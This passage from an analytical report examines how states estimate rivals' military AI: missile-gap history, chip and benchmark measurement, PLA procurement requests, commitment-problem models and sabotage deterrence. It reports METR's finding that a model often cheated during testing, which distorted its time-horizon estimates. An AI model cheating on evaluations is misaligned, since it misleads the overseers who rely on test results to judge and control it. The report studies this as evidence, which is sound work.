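| Air Force estimate, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Later estimate of first-generation deployment | 4 |

The majority forecast was at least 35 times too high by this count. The Soviet test range also had launch pads, so the number of missiles that crews could have fired is a little less certain. Even the corrected estimate was probably more than double the true number.

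One of the Air Force's reasons for its figure of 50 was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM force. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took a rival's firmness as evidence of its military strength. Here an intelligence chief did reason that way, and it made his estimate less accurate, because Soviet propaganda had been exaggerating the country's missile strength.

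The agencies did much better with shorter-range missiles, so Soviet secrecy did not make every estimate unreliable. In 1959 they forecast 250 launchers in the two main classes for mid-1961, and in September 1961 they estimated that there were about 250 to 300.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a talking paper, maintained that the estimates had contributed to the crisis without causing it. It said the public had compared the missiles the Soviet Union might build with those the United States planned to build, while American intelligence "did not make comparisons as such". The agency had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the public panicked about the balance of power when there was no official net assessment of it.

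### Chips, data centres and algorithms

Estimating how much AI adds to a rival's forces is harder than counting launchers. A government has to assess the rival's chips and data centres, its algorithms for turning computing power into capable models, and its armed forces' ability to adopt those models and use them successfully against an enemy who is trying to defeat them.

Hardware is the easiest part of AI-based military power to see. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney's blog post about AI and Fearon's theory, argues that outsiders can estimate the capacity of data centres from satellite images and other open sources. A large data centre needs a building, a power supply and cooling equipment. It cannot use more electricity than reaches it, which limits how far an analyst can underestimate its capacity.

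Estimates below that ceiling can still be wrong. A photograph of a roof does not show which generation of chips is underneath, how many of them are running, or who is using them. Suppose an analyst knows that a site draws 100 megawatts, but could be wrong by a factor of two about how much computing the chips deliver per watt, and by the same factor about the share used for military work. The site's military computing could then be four times the estimate, or a quarter of it. Chips that a country rents abroad also add to its total, even though they are not on its territory.

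Countries can also exaggerate their visible hardware. Delaney repeats a story that the Soviet Union had the same fighter planes fly over a military parade, loop round beyond the horizon and fly over again, so that foreign observers would overestimate how many it had.

Algorithms are much harder to measure. Delaney points out that it is difficult to tell from a distance what a data centre is running or what a rival's best models can do, and expects this to get worse as developers keep their most advanced models internal for longer. A government may know a good deal about its own country's unreleased models while its rival can see only the data centre. This kind of private information can make bargaining fail.

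A recent case suggests how large the error can be. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games as it plays them. GPT-5.6 Sol, made by the American company OpenAI, scored low on it, which puzzled the company because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the problem to the software through which the model played. The scores tripled after OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and the software condensed long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenAI's software to solve all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

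Neither the chips nor the model changed, so a foreign government watching OpenAI's data centres would have seen no difference. A spy who stole the model might not have learned much more, since even its makers were puzzled by its low scores.

### What a test score measures

Test scores are the main public evidence of what an AI model can do, and a foreign ministry can read them as easily as anyone else. But a score depends on the software around the model, which testers call a harness, and on the rules for marking answers, as well as on the model itself, so it is a less precise measure of the model than it appears.

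ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports two scores for the same model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

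The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning effort setting did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Press reports then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The comparison made Astra look almost thirteen times as good. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol, which is still a very large advance. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the different harnesses. An intelligence analyst who relied on the news that week would have started from scores that weren't comparable, even though nobody had concealed anything.

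Both of Astra's scores are accurate, but an air force would connect the model to its own sensors, databases and procedures, so neither score shows how well the model would perform there. Depending on how well it built this harness, the air force might get more out of the model than a civilian tester did, or it could waste most of the model's ability.

Marking rules can have an even larger effect. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to cheat during testing, so METR had to decide how to mark those attempts.

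| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this method put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, both made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Counting the cheating as success would multiply the estimate by more than twenty. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate has a very wide interval. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and instead judged the model by other scores that OpenAI had shared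 and by the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

How a military analyst should score cheating by an AI depends on the task. Finding a way in that nobody intended may be the skill that matters when breaking into an enemy's network. But a system that only appears to succeed at planning fuel deliveries has failed, and its commander may not discover this until trucks run out of fuel. The same behaviour could make a rival's AI more dangerous in one use and less reliable in another, so even a perfect measurement would not give a single figure for its military value.

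### From scores to a national lead

Estimates of the US lead over China in AI depend on these scores. An analyst can measure the lead in months by finding how long ago a US model first reached the score that the best Chinese model has now. The result varies with the test, the harness and the models that the analyst counts as each country's best.

METR's readings show how much an analyst's decision about how to score cheating can change the result from the same test data. Suppose that the time horizon of the leading country's models doubles every four months, and that its newest model is GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival country's best model, which does not cheat, has a horizon of 11.3 hours. The two countries are level if cheating counts as failure, but if it counts as success, the leader's horizon is about 24 times as long. That takes between four and five doublings, so the rival is about a year and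 a half behind.

A test that has become too easy creates the opposite problem. When one model scores 99.9 percent, a much better model can score at most 0.1 points higher. Two countries could then have nearly the same score while one was gaining a lead over the other.

Verbal judgements about the gap also vary. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes China as competitive with the United States in developing large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), but as trailing it in the most advanced models. Both descriptions can be true, because a country can compete in a field without leading it, but each alone would give a reader a rather different picture of the balance.

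Scores and leads measured in months don't cover models that a country has not released. If American companies held their best models back for longer than Chinese companies did, the measured gap would be smaller than the real one. Comparisons of the best models also leave out what each model costs to run and whether soldiers have access to it. Probasco and colleagues warn that American companies' lead in the most advanced models does not mean the US military will do better than China's at putting AI to use.

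### What armed forces buy and use

Armed forces, like whole economies, can take a long time to adopt a new technology, and they have more reason than most organisations to hide their progress. Open sources still provide some evidence. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. They selected the documents with keywords and a language model, used the model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese text during their analysis.

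Some of the requests were very specific. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to detect American ships and submarines, to create and detect deepfakes, and to predict political events from news and social media. A request for software to test encryption mentioned what was probably a standard that the Japanese government used until 2013. For this reason, the researchers suggested that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones.

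The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants but much weaker evidence of what it has. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether a given request led to a working product or whether any unit adopted it. Most budgets were relatively small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that much of the work was experimental. The documents included no major weapons systems or classified programmes. The PLA published them partly to attract companies that do not usually work with the military, so the documents may overrepresent what such companies sell.

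The total of 9,000 is also easy to misuse because it is a count of documents, not a measure of strength. One request may be for a large decision-making system and another for a small sensor tool. Some requests cover several techniques or tasks and others give too little detail to classify, so the researchers decided not to count them by category.

The 1959 estimate had a similar weakness. American analysts predicted what the Soviet Union would build from what they thought its planners would want, but it chose to deploy very few of its first, cumbersome missiles while it developed a better one. Procurement requests are better evidence than a guess about requirements, because they come from the PLA itself. But an analyst who treated them as a list of equipment would still be inferring what a military has from what it wants.

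The requests also support opposite readings. Their breadth could mean that the PLA is modernising quickly. Its interest in decision-support systems could equally be a sign of weakness, since the PLA sees them as a way to compensate for perceived shortcomings in its officers. Probasco and colleagues conclude that China is taking meaningful steps towards military AI, but acknowledge that they have no information on how well the systems perform. Other researchers will find it hard to check this interpretation because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withhold references to individual ones, though they invite readers to contact them about sources.

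An incident from January 2024 shows how a weaker source can mislead. On 12 January the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that a PLA laboratory had tested its military AI on two Chinese commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie and iFlyTek's Spark. According to the report, the military system converted sensor data and frontline reports into text or images, passed them to the commercial models and then queried the models without human involvement. On the next trading day Baidu's shares fell 11.5 percent in Hong Kong, cutting its market value by about 36 billion Hong Kong dollars.

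The report rested on one Chinese journal article by researchers at a PLA university. *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu*, a detailed critique in the China newsletter Pekingnology, argues that the article described no existing military AI. The researchers proposed a design for one and called their work a preliminary idea. Their "experiments" consisted of three prompts, two to Ernie and one to Spark, and the critique concludes that people typed them by hand.

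Much of the dispute is about the Chinese word for "fully automatic". The newspaper took it to mean that no humans were involved in the process. Pekingnology says that in context the word referred to a chatbot generating an answer, which the researchers then used as the next prompt.

The newspaper also reported that the models had predicted the American military's next move in a simulated invasion of Libya in 2011. The prompt, as translated by Pekingnology, lists F-111F bombers and asks for a plan to attack Muammar Gaddafi's headquarters, and Ernie's answer assigns aircraft to the carriers *America* and *Coral Sea*. These details match the American air raid on Libya in April 1986. Histories of that raid were widely available, so a plausible answer from Ernie would be weak evidence that it could make predictions.

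Pekingnology's account of what the article contained is the more convincing one. But its claim that there was no military AI goes further than the evidence, because an article that documents no such system cannot show that the PLA had none elsewhere. The newspaper's broader suggestion, that the PLA was interested in commercial language models, was reasonable. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied include some for models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. The article was poor evidence for that interest, but better evidence later supported it, so an analyst who rejected the conclusion along with the article would also have been wrong.

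### An enemy who adapts

Even a complete inventory of a rival's AI would not show how it would perform in battle. An enemy will look for a model's weaknesses and exploit them, whereas the games in a test like ARC-AGI-3 do not change in response to those weaknesses. If a targeting system recognises ships by their shape or radio signals, a navy can alter both. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States respond to China's interest in AI surveillance with deception and with technology to defeat sensors. The value of a Chinese detection system would then depend partly on American measures that its designers had never seen.

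Estimates of an AI system's military value could be very wrong, because one successful countermeasure could make the system almost useless until its owner found a fix. Each side's strength therefore depends partly on how fast it can find fixes, which the other side cannot measure accurately before a war. Often the owner will not know its own system's value either.

These errors can compound. Suppose that the military effect of AI is the product of hardware, algorithms, adoption and performance in battle, and that an analyst is typically wrong by a factor of two about each. If the four errors are independent, some cancel out, and the typical combined error is a factor of 2 to the power √4, or 4. If they all go in the same direction, it is 2 to the power 4, or 16. The second case is quite possible, because an analyst who expects a rival to be strong may choose the higher estimate whenever the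 evidence is unclear. In 1959, a belief about Soviet aims similarly helped to determine the estimate of Soviet missile numbers.

### How much outsiders can still know

One could reasonably argue that all this exaggerates the problem. The missile gap ended after about four years, and the CIA credits spies, intercepted communications and photographs, the same sources that had seemed most promising at the start. By September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to deploy ICBMs, but that was enough to replace a forecast of 140 to 200 with an estimate of 10 to 25.

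AI offers some comparable evidence. Outsiders can count data centres, and governments might one day agree to let inspectors verify how each side uses its chips. Researchers publish much of their work, and anyone can test a model that its developer has released. Delaney thinks that a country with spies in a rival's leading AI project would know its capabilities and plans fairly well. In one respect, a spy could do better with AI than with missiles, because a stolen model is a full working copy that the thief's government can test at home.

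Errors about AI also matter only if they change a government's view of who would win, and by enough to outweigh what it would lose by fighting. When one state is far stronger than another, even a large mistake about its software may make little difference. The problem is most serious between states that are close in strength, or where AI could decide the outcome.

AI capabilities can change faster than missile forces could. A Soviet missile complex took about two years to build and could not move, so a photograph from the summer of 1961 was still informative months later. By contrast, OpenAI tripled a model's scores by changing two settings. Even an accurate spy report on a rival's AI could therefore be out of date by the time a leader read it.

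The other difference is that finding the missiles largely showed how many there were, whereas having a model does not show what it can do. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol directly, had other scores from OpenAI, and still got estimates ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270. Spying can reduce the advantage a government has from knowing its own secrets, but it helps much less when the evidence is ambiguous even to people who have all of it. Two governments with the same information about the same model could still disagree about how strong it makes its owner.

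## How slow change and sudden breakthroughs shift power

An accurate estimate of today's balance of power isn't always enough to keep the peace, because governments also bargain over the future. Two states may agree about who would win a war this year and still fight if both expect the answer to change next year. Gradual change carries a different danger, because one side may not notice it. Both dangers matter for AI, since some researchers expect it to strengthen armed forces over decades, as electricity did, while others think one country could pull far ahead quickly.

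### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

Fearon identified a commitment problem that can arise when one state, A, is rising and another, B, is declining. B might leave A in peace if A promised to keep treating B generously once A was stronger. A may sincerely want to make that promise, but no court would enforce it, and a stronger A would have good reason to ask for more. B can foresee this and may decide to fight while its chances are still good.

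Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the coming change has to be. In Powell's model, the two states divide a benefit worth 1 in each period, here called a year, forever. A benefit next year counts for only δ times as much as the same benefit now, so with δ at 0.9 the whole stream is worth 10 today. Either state can go to war instead, and the winner takes the whole stream, less a fraction d that the fighting destroys. State A's chance of winning is p this year and p′ from next year on.

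If B fights now, it expects to get (1 − p)(1 − d) of the stream. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole of this year's benefit. From next year A could secure p′(1 − d) of the remaining stream by fighting, so it would never settle for less, and B can count on no more than what is left. B fights when war is worth more than this best credible offer. For this case, Powell's general condition comes down to

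δp′ − p > d/(1 − d).

The left side measures how far power shifts in a year, and the right side measures how much a war would waste. In the table, δ is 0.9 and A's chance of winning starts at 0.3.

| A's chance next year | Fraction that war destroys | Value to B of fighting now | Value to B of the best credible peace | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.1 | 6.30 | 5.14 | War |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 5.60 | 5.68 | Peace |
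| 0.33 | 0.1 | 6.30 | 7.33 | Peace |

The last row shows the first of ten yearly steps of 0.03, which together raise A's chance from 0.3 to 0.6, the same level as the jump. None of the steps leads to war, because the left side of the condition is slightly below zero at each one and would have to exceed 0.11. B can take most of the benefit while it is strong and give up a little more each year. For B to prefer war, A's chance would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.46 in a single year.

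The "year" stands for the time the two states need to reach a new bargain, so what counts as sudden depends on diplomacy as well as technology. The condition also depends on how destructive a war would be. If fighting would destroy half of everything at stake, the right side equals 1 and no shift in power is large enough to satisfy the condition. Two nuclear powers might well expect a war between them to be that destructive.

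Powell also thinks commitment problems explain other wars besides preventive ones. Fearon had allowed that if a prize cannot be divided, there might, in principle, be no deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Powell replies that the two states could draw lots for it, with the same odds as a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw could refuse to hand over the prize. A concession can create the same problem if it strengthens the state that receives it. For instance, a government that gave up its access to advanced chips to settle a dispute would be less able to resist the next demand.

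All of this assumes that both states know what p′ will be. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops that assumption and has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause war in that model, but the older models predict too much of it. The numbers above can show why in a simple case. Suppose war destroys a tenth of the stream, and B thinks A is equally likely to jump to 0.6 or to stay at 0.3. The average p′ is then 0.45, the left side of the condition is 0.105, and B narrowly prefers peace. B would fight only if it put the chance of the jump above about 52 percent. If the possible jump were to 0.9, that threshold would fall to about 26 percent. A government's forecast of AI progress could therefore decide whether it fights, even if both states agree on the present balance.

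### When one side misses a slow rise

Ten small steps are harmless in Powell's model because B sees each one and adjusts. Suppose instead that A knows its power has risen to 0.6, while B still believes it is 0.3. If the two sides' combined losses from a war would equal 0.2 of the prize, their 0.3 disagreement is larger than those losses, and no division is acceptable to both. If A gains 0.03 a year, B would only have to miss seven years of growth for the gap to exceed 0.2.

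An unnoticed rise can be more dangerous than a sudden one. When war destroys a fifth of the stream, as in the second row of the table, B keeps the peace despite a jump to 0.6 that both sides can see coming. If war were equally destructive but B still believed A was at 0.3 when it was really at 0.6, A would insist on at least 0.48 of the benefit, but B would concede at most 0.44.

The declining state's beliefs also differ between the two routes to war. After a breakthrough, it may attack because it fears being weaker later. When a rival's slow rise goes unrecognised, the declining state is complacent and refuses concessions it would make if it knew the rival's true strength. The rising state may then use force to get what it was refused. Russia treated Japan in roughly this way before 1904.

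### How slowly electricity changed war

Writers on AI often compare it with electricity, but few have examined how electricity affected armed forces. Ding and Dafoe (2021) tried to do so in *Engines of Power*. They treat AI and electricity as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many different uses across many industries, and bring benefits mainly when other technologies change around them. Screws don't qualify because, although almost every industry uses them, their only use is to fasten things.

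The benefits of a new technology arrive slowly because they depend on other changes. Factories once ran all their machines from one central steam engine, through shafts and belts. Replacing that engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came after factories rebuilt the whole system to give each machine its own motor, which also required better machine tools.

Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces went through a similar change with electricity. Inventors produced a practical dynamo in 1871 and a steam turbine generator in 1884. Electricity played a notable part in the First World War, and its military uses kept expanding between the wars. They included wireless for coordinating fleets, searchlights against night attacks, motors for submarines and electrical systems for aiming guns. Electricity also made civilian industry more productive, so a country could produce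 more weapons of every kind. A foreign analyst could not have judged how much the military balance had shifted by looking at any single electric weapon.

Countries also differed in how much they gained. Ding and Dafoe's main claim is that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on skilled people, firms and infrastructure in the civilian economy. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak, and by their calculation it took until 1930 to match Britain's 1910 output of electricity per person. A foreign observer who saw only the countermeasures might easily have overrated Russia.

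To check that Russia's problem was its electrical industry and not a general slowness to adopt weapons, Ding and Dafoe look at its record on submarines for comparison, which they class as a narrower technology. The comparison is sensible but imperfect, because they also count the submarine's diesel-electric propulsion as a military use of electricity.

Other scholars expect general-purpose technologies to spread quickly from leaders to laggards, since private firms develop them and the fixed costs are fairly low. If so, AI should narrow military gaps. Ding and Dafoe expect its effects to take longer, and they doubt that rising powers will use it to leap past the United States. But they rely heavily on one historical case, electricity. Unlike electrical machines, AI may be able to help design its own successors, and that difference may matter a great deal.

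### Two misread trends before 1914

Aaron Friedberg's *The Weary Titan* (1988) describes how British officials between 1895 and 1905 came to recognise, late and at different times, that their country was losing ground. No office compared Britain's economic, financial, naval and military position as a whole, and departments relied on their own measures. When Joseph Chamberlain campaigned for tariffs in 1903, he pointed to the growth of foreign industry, and free traders could answer that Britain's own trade was growing too. Both claims were true, but only Chamberlain's concerned relative power. The Admiralty could judge Britain's relative position more easily because it could count foreign battleships.

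Britain's experience also shows that recognizing a shift in power late does not have to lead to war. Britain gave way to the United States in the western hemisphere and made an alliance with Japan in 1902, which eased the strain on its navy in Asia. By the reasoning above, the risk of war was highest before Britain made these adjustments. Britain may have been lucky that the United States did not press harder while British officials were still coming to recognize the shift.

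Governments made a different mistake about Russia. William Wohlforth's *The Perception of Power* (1987) found that their views of Russian strength before 1914 did not simply follow the material measures that scholars use today. Defeat by Japan in 1905 made Russia look weak, but within a few years many of the same observers were alarmed by its growth.

German leaders were especially afraid of a Russian military programme due for completion in 1917. Russia's population and industry had been growing for decades, and such gradual growth seems harmless by itself. But the programme attached a date to that growth, so the slow trend started to look like a sudden jump. It is hard to say whether German leaders overrated the trend. Russia lost badly at Tannenberg in August 1914 and its government collapsed in 1917, but the collapse followed nearly three years of war and doesn't show how strong Russia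 would have become in peacetime.

This suggests that the difference between slow change and a breakthrough depends partly on how leaders see the change. A government that has ignored a rival's progress in AI for years and then discovers it all at once could make the German mistake of assuming that the next few years will bring an equally large surprise.

### The case for a sudden shift

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AI might produce a real jump in power. Artificial general intelligence would match the most competent people at most cognitive tasks, including AI research, so it could help build a system that was even better at that research. AI could also improve the design and production of chips. If each gain made the next one come sooner, one state might reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable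 than any human, well before the others.

The pace of AI progress depends heavily on the strength of the feedback, meaning how much each generation of AI speeds up development of the next. Suppose the first new generation takes twelve months to develop. If each generation halves the time needed for the next, five generations take just under two years. If each generation saves only a tenth of the time, five take a little over four years, not much less than the five years they would take without feedback.

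Rendall and colleagues say the early stages of this feedback are arguably visible, because AI agents that write software now have a crucial role in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would then advance more than ten times faster within five years. These are opinions, and estimates of when such AI will arrive have since moved considerably earlier. Rendall and colleagues also call the future of AI highly uncertain.

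Delaney sees a significant risk of war as one state approaches superintelligence, and attributes it more to the commitment problem than to private information. He calls such a war pre-emptive, but in this report's terms it is preventive, because the attacker fears its rival's future power rather than an imminent attack.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it, in which case they would not fear a sudden jump. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

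### What could slow the leader down

A better model does not strengthen an army until the army can use it. Sceptics whom Rendall and colleagues cite make this point about procurement, production and integration. Suppose it takes one year to develop a capability and five more to buy the equipment, connect it to existing systems and train the troops. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls from six years to 5.1. A rival that is six months behind in research could still field the capability first if it needed only four years for purchasing, integration and training.

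The delay between an advance in AI and its military effect will vary with the use. A new model that finds weaknesses in computer networks may need no new equipment, while one that guides aircraft will need airframes, sensors and trained crews. So even if AI advances abruptly, it might improve cyber operations years before it improves air or naval ones. Rivals could shorten a lead in the meantime by stealing the model, and some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

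Researchers have good public evidence of how fast AI models are improving but very little of how fast armed forces are adopting them. GPT-6 Astra's large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that models are improving quickly, but the Chinese army's published requests for AI do not show what its units can use. *Artificial Intelligence and the US-China Balance of Power* (Chang, 2025) finds that the existing debate suffers from scarce data and imprecise concepts.

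Neither piece of evidence settles whether the feedback has begun in earnest. Fast progress could also come from more spending on chips and staff. How much of the research AI does is also a poor guide to how much it speeds up the research. If AI instantly did four fifths of the work on a project and the rest took people as long as before, the project would go at most five times as fast. If half of the time were spent waiting for experiments to run, AI that did everything else instantly could only double the speed.

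Better evidence of a coming breakthrough would be comparable advances arriving at ever shorter intervals while spending on computing power and staff stayed level. A widening gap between the leader and countries with similar hardware would also suggest one. For military power, the useful measure is how long a new model takes to reach ordinary units and change the result of an exercise against an opponent trying to defeat it. If that still takes several years while models improve every few months, the electricity comparison is probably the better guide.

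Outsiders can observe little of this, so a government that fears a rival's breakthrough may have to choose before it has the evidence.

### Attacking a programme that may not exist

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) studies this choice. Most earlier work on preventive war assumed that power shifts because one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro point out that most large and rapid shifts come from decisions to invest in arms, and a rival can deter such decisions. If B can see exactly what A is doing, A knows that B would attack before a weapons programme was finished, so A does not start one and there is no war.

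If B cannot see A's programme, A may be tempted to finish it in secret and present B with the result. Because B knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence that A is building anything.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose B would lose 1 if A acquired the weapon, and would lose 0.25 by launching an attack that reliably stopped the programme. B should then attack whenever it puts the chance that A has a programme above one in four. B initially puts that chance at one in two. Its spies would detect half of all real programmes, and they find nothing. That lowers the chance to one in three, so B attacks, even though there is a two-in-three chance that A has no programme. If B's spies could detect nine programmes in ten, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 9 percent, and B would not attack.

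Lowering the cost of an attack makes B more willing to attack targets that may be innocent. At a cost of 0.05, B would attack even if the chance of guilt were only 9 percent, and ten out of eleven of its targets would then be innocent.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, claiming that it had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s, American officials gave little weight to inspections before the invasion that found no stockpiles.

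The theory explains how a government could reason its way into such a war, but it may not fully explain this one. The American government had other aims in Iraq, and many critics believe its leaders decided on war first and then interpreted the intelligence to support it. Jervis described this pattern when he wrote that estimates often follow policy. To the extent that the critics are right, better intelligence might not have prevented the invasion.

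Iraq also shows that ambiguity can protect a weak state only up to a point. Rivals may hold back from attacking a state that might already have a terrible weapon, but if they think it might soon get one, they may attack early because waiting would leave them worse off. Doubt about AI could easily prompt an early attack, since outsiders can rarely tell what a data centre is being used to train.

### Threatening sabotage to prevent a breakthrough

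Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, and so deter one another from trying. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that detected such a bid could covertly interfere with the training of the rival's models, escalate to cyberattacks on its data centres, and in the extreme case bomb them.

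Debs and Monteiro's result for visible programmes supports the idea. If states can see a bid for dominance early and reliably stop it, nobody gains by starting one, so states should seldom have to carry out the threat. Powell's condition gives a further reason to take the idea seriously, because sabotage could help just by delaying the bid. If war destroys a tenth of the stream, a jump from 0.3 to 0.6 in one year leads to war, but the same rise in three yearly steps of 0.1 does not.

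A state may sabotage a rival by mistake if it cannot tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI development. Suppose it would lose only 0.02 by launching a covert cyberattack, but 1 if a rival's bid succeeded. It should then attack whenever it thinks the chance of a bid is above 2 percent, and at that threshold 98 out of 100 targets would be making no such bid. Because sabotage does the saboteur so little harm, the threat of it is easier to believe, but mistaken attacks are also more likely.

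Frequent mistakes would also weaken the deterrent, because a state has a reason to hold back only if doing so protects it. If rivals would sabotage 80 percent of bids for dominance but also 60 percent of innocent projects, restraint reduces a state's risk of sabotage by only a quarter. The target may also be unable to tell an attack meant to slow one project from the start of a war.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would work even against the right target. They are unsure whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and a physical attack on data centres in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power. Destroying a data centre would also leave the rival's researchers and their methods intact. The saboteur would then have to estimate how much delay it had caused, which may be as hard as estimating the rival's progress.

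Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer partial answers to this. Under their proposal, states would agree in advance which projects are threatening and which acceptable, and make clear how they would escalate. They would put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also accept more transparency, including inspections that use AI to check what a rival is doing without exposing its secrets.

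Siting data centres away from cities would make an attack less deadly, but it would not help an attacker identify the right target. Agreed definitions help only if a state can check whether its rival is observing them, so inspection matters most. If inspectors could reliably recognise a bid for dominance, a report that found no such bid would be credible, and an innocent state would have much less to fear. Without reliable inspections, the states most willing to use sabotage would often be acting on little more than suspicion.

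## How states come to overrate or underrate military AI

A government that has to act on ambiguous evidence about AI can misjudge its own systems or a rival's. Because power is relative, overrating its own systems or underrating its rival's makes it too confident of winning a war, and the opposite errors make it too pessimistic.

| Error | Estimate of its own chances | Decision the error invites |
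|---|---|---|
| Overrating its own AI | Too high | An attack, or a threat it cannot back up |
| Underrating the rival's AI | Too high | Provocation, or refusal of a reasonable demand |
| Overrating the rival's AI | Too low | Arms racing, or a pre-emptive strike |
| Underrating its own AI | Too low | A needless concession, or late adoption |

Suppose that A and B are evenly matched, that B knows this, and that each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, whoever wins. B will concede up to 0.6 of the prize to avoid war. If A overrates its AI and puts its chance of winning at 0.75, it insists on at least 0.65 and they fight. If A puts its chance at 0.25, it will settle for anything above 0.15, although with a correct estimate it would hold out for at least 0.4. In a single bargain, then, overconfidence can cause a war, while pessimism just leads a state to accept a bad deal.

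Britain's concessions over Czechoslovakia in 1938 partly fit the pessimistic case. British planners had greatly overestimated the casualties that German bombers would cause, and fear of bombing was one of several reasons the government gave way at Munich.

Pessimism becomes dangerous when a state thinks no concession will make it safe. It may expect to fall further behind, which creates the commitment problem, or it may fear that its rival is about to disarm it. States usually respond by building more weapons. Alarm about the missile gap, for example, helped justify an American build-up that continued after the gap had disappeared.

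### The belief in a quick victory before 1914

Many European officers before the First World War believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly, a belief that political scientists call the cult of the offensive. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia. France also planned to attack. But machine guns and quick-firing artillery made it extremely deadly to cross open ground, and railways often brought up a defender's reserves faster than an attacker could advance on foot. About 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August 1914 alone. By the end of the year trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland.

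Officers had some warning of this from the Russo-Japanese War, where foreign observers saw trenches, barbed wire and machine guns in use. But the observers also saw Japanese infantry take such positions despite terrible losses, so an officer who already believed in the attack could conclude that determined troops would still get through. Jervis's statement that all the participants expected a short war is a little too strong, because Helmuth von Moltke, who commanded the German army in 1914, had warned the Kaiser years earlier to expect a long and exhausting one.

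Two sides can share this mistake, agree on every estimate, and still fight. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and striking first makes no real difference, but both believe that whoever strikes first has a 65 percent chance of winning. If each would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the prize by fighting, each expects a first strike to be worth 55 percent of the prize and insists on more than that to keep the peace. Their demands add up to more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both.

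Leaders could make a similar mistake about whether AI helps the attacker or the defender. Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2025), guesses that AI will favour the defender in conventional war. AI should improve targeting for both sides, but attackers would be more exposed because they have to cross open ground. He also expects AI to make military networks easier to break into, which would leave commanders less confident in any complex operation. If this affected both sides about equally, it could be a mild force for peace. He sees more danger in a one-sided advantage, such as the ability to disable an enemy's command systems while protecting one's own.

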